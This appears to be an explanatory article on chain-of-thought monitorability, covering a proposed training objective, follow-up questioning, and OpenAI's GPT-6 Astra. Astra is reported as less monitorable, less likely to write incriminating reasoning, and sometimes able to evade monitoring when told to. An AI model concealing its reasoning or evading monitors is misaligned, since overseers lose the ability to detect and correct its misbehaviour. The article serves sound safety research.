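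Anwar and colleagues' main reply is that the training involves no monitor, so the model gets no information about what a particular monitor misses. The penalty on private meanings should also discourage a new code, though it can't remove one that the starting model already has. In one test, the training did not meaningfully increase the model's ability to control its reasoning on request. These are good reasons to prefer this objective to rewarding a monitor's approval. But all the damaged models were artificial, and nobody yet knows whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning with ordinary rewards.

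A safer option is to leave the reasoning alone and ask the model follow-up questions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, reports that monitors do better if they can also read the model's reasoning as it answers them.

### GPT-6 Astra

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed, warned that oversight through chains of thought may be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

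Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. OpenAI had earlier said it was reassuring for safety that reasoning models had poor control over their chains of thought. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

More encouragingly, OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so Astra may be able to conceal only misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. OpenAI also says Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. It monitors all of Astra's external work with tools, but relies mainly on the model's own alignment, with monitoring as an additional safeguard.

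Falling monitorability makes some other safety results harder to interpret. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often the model's reasoning discusses how graders or monitors will judge it. According to a September 9 revision, this measure counts only what the model puts into words. If a future model scores lower, it may have stopped taking graders into account or just stopped mentioning them.

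OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra being more capable. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, quotes the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak, who attributes it to "a jump in intelligence" and not to architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning. This is plausible, because a more capable model can do more without writing anything down. Astra does pass each token through some of its layers repeatedly, and Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts fear other companies will take this kind of hidden reasoning further.

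But Korbak's statement rules out only some of the ways reinforcement learning can change the text. Even if no grader sees the reasoning, penalties on answers can still spread to it, and a flawed reward can teach a habit that the reasoning never mentions. OpenAI says it is investigating whether it can reverse Astra's greater control over its own reasoning in future training runs. It is also looking into training methods that encourage monitorability without encouraging concealment, and into monitors that use a model's internal activations instead of its text.
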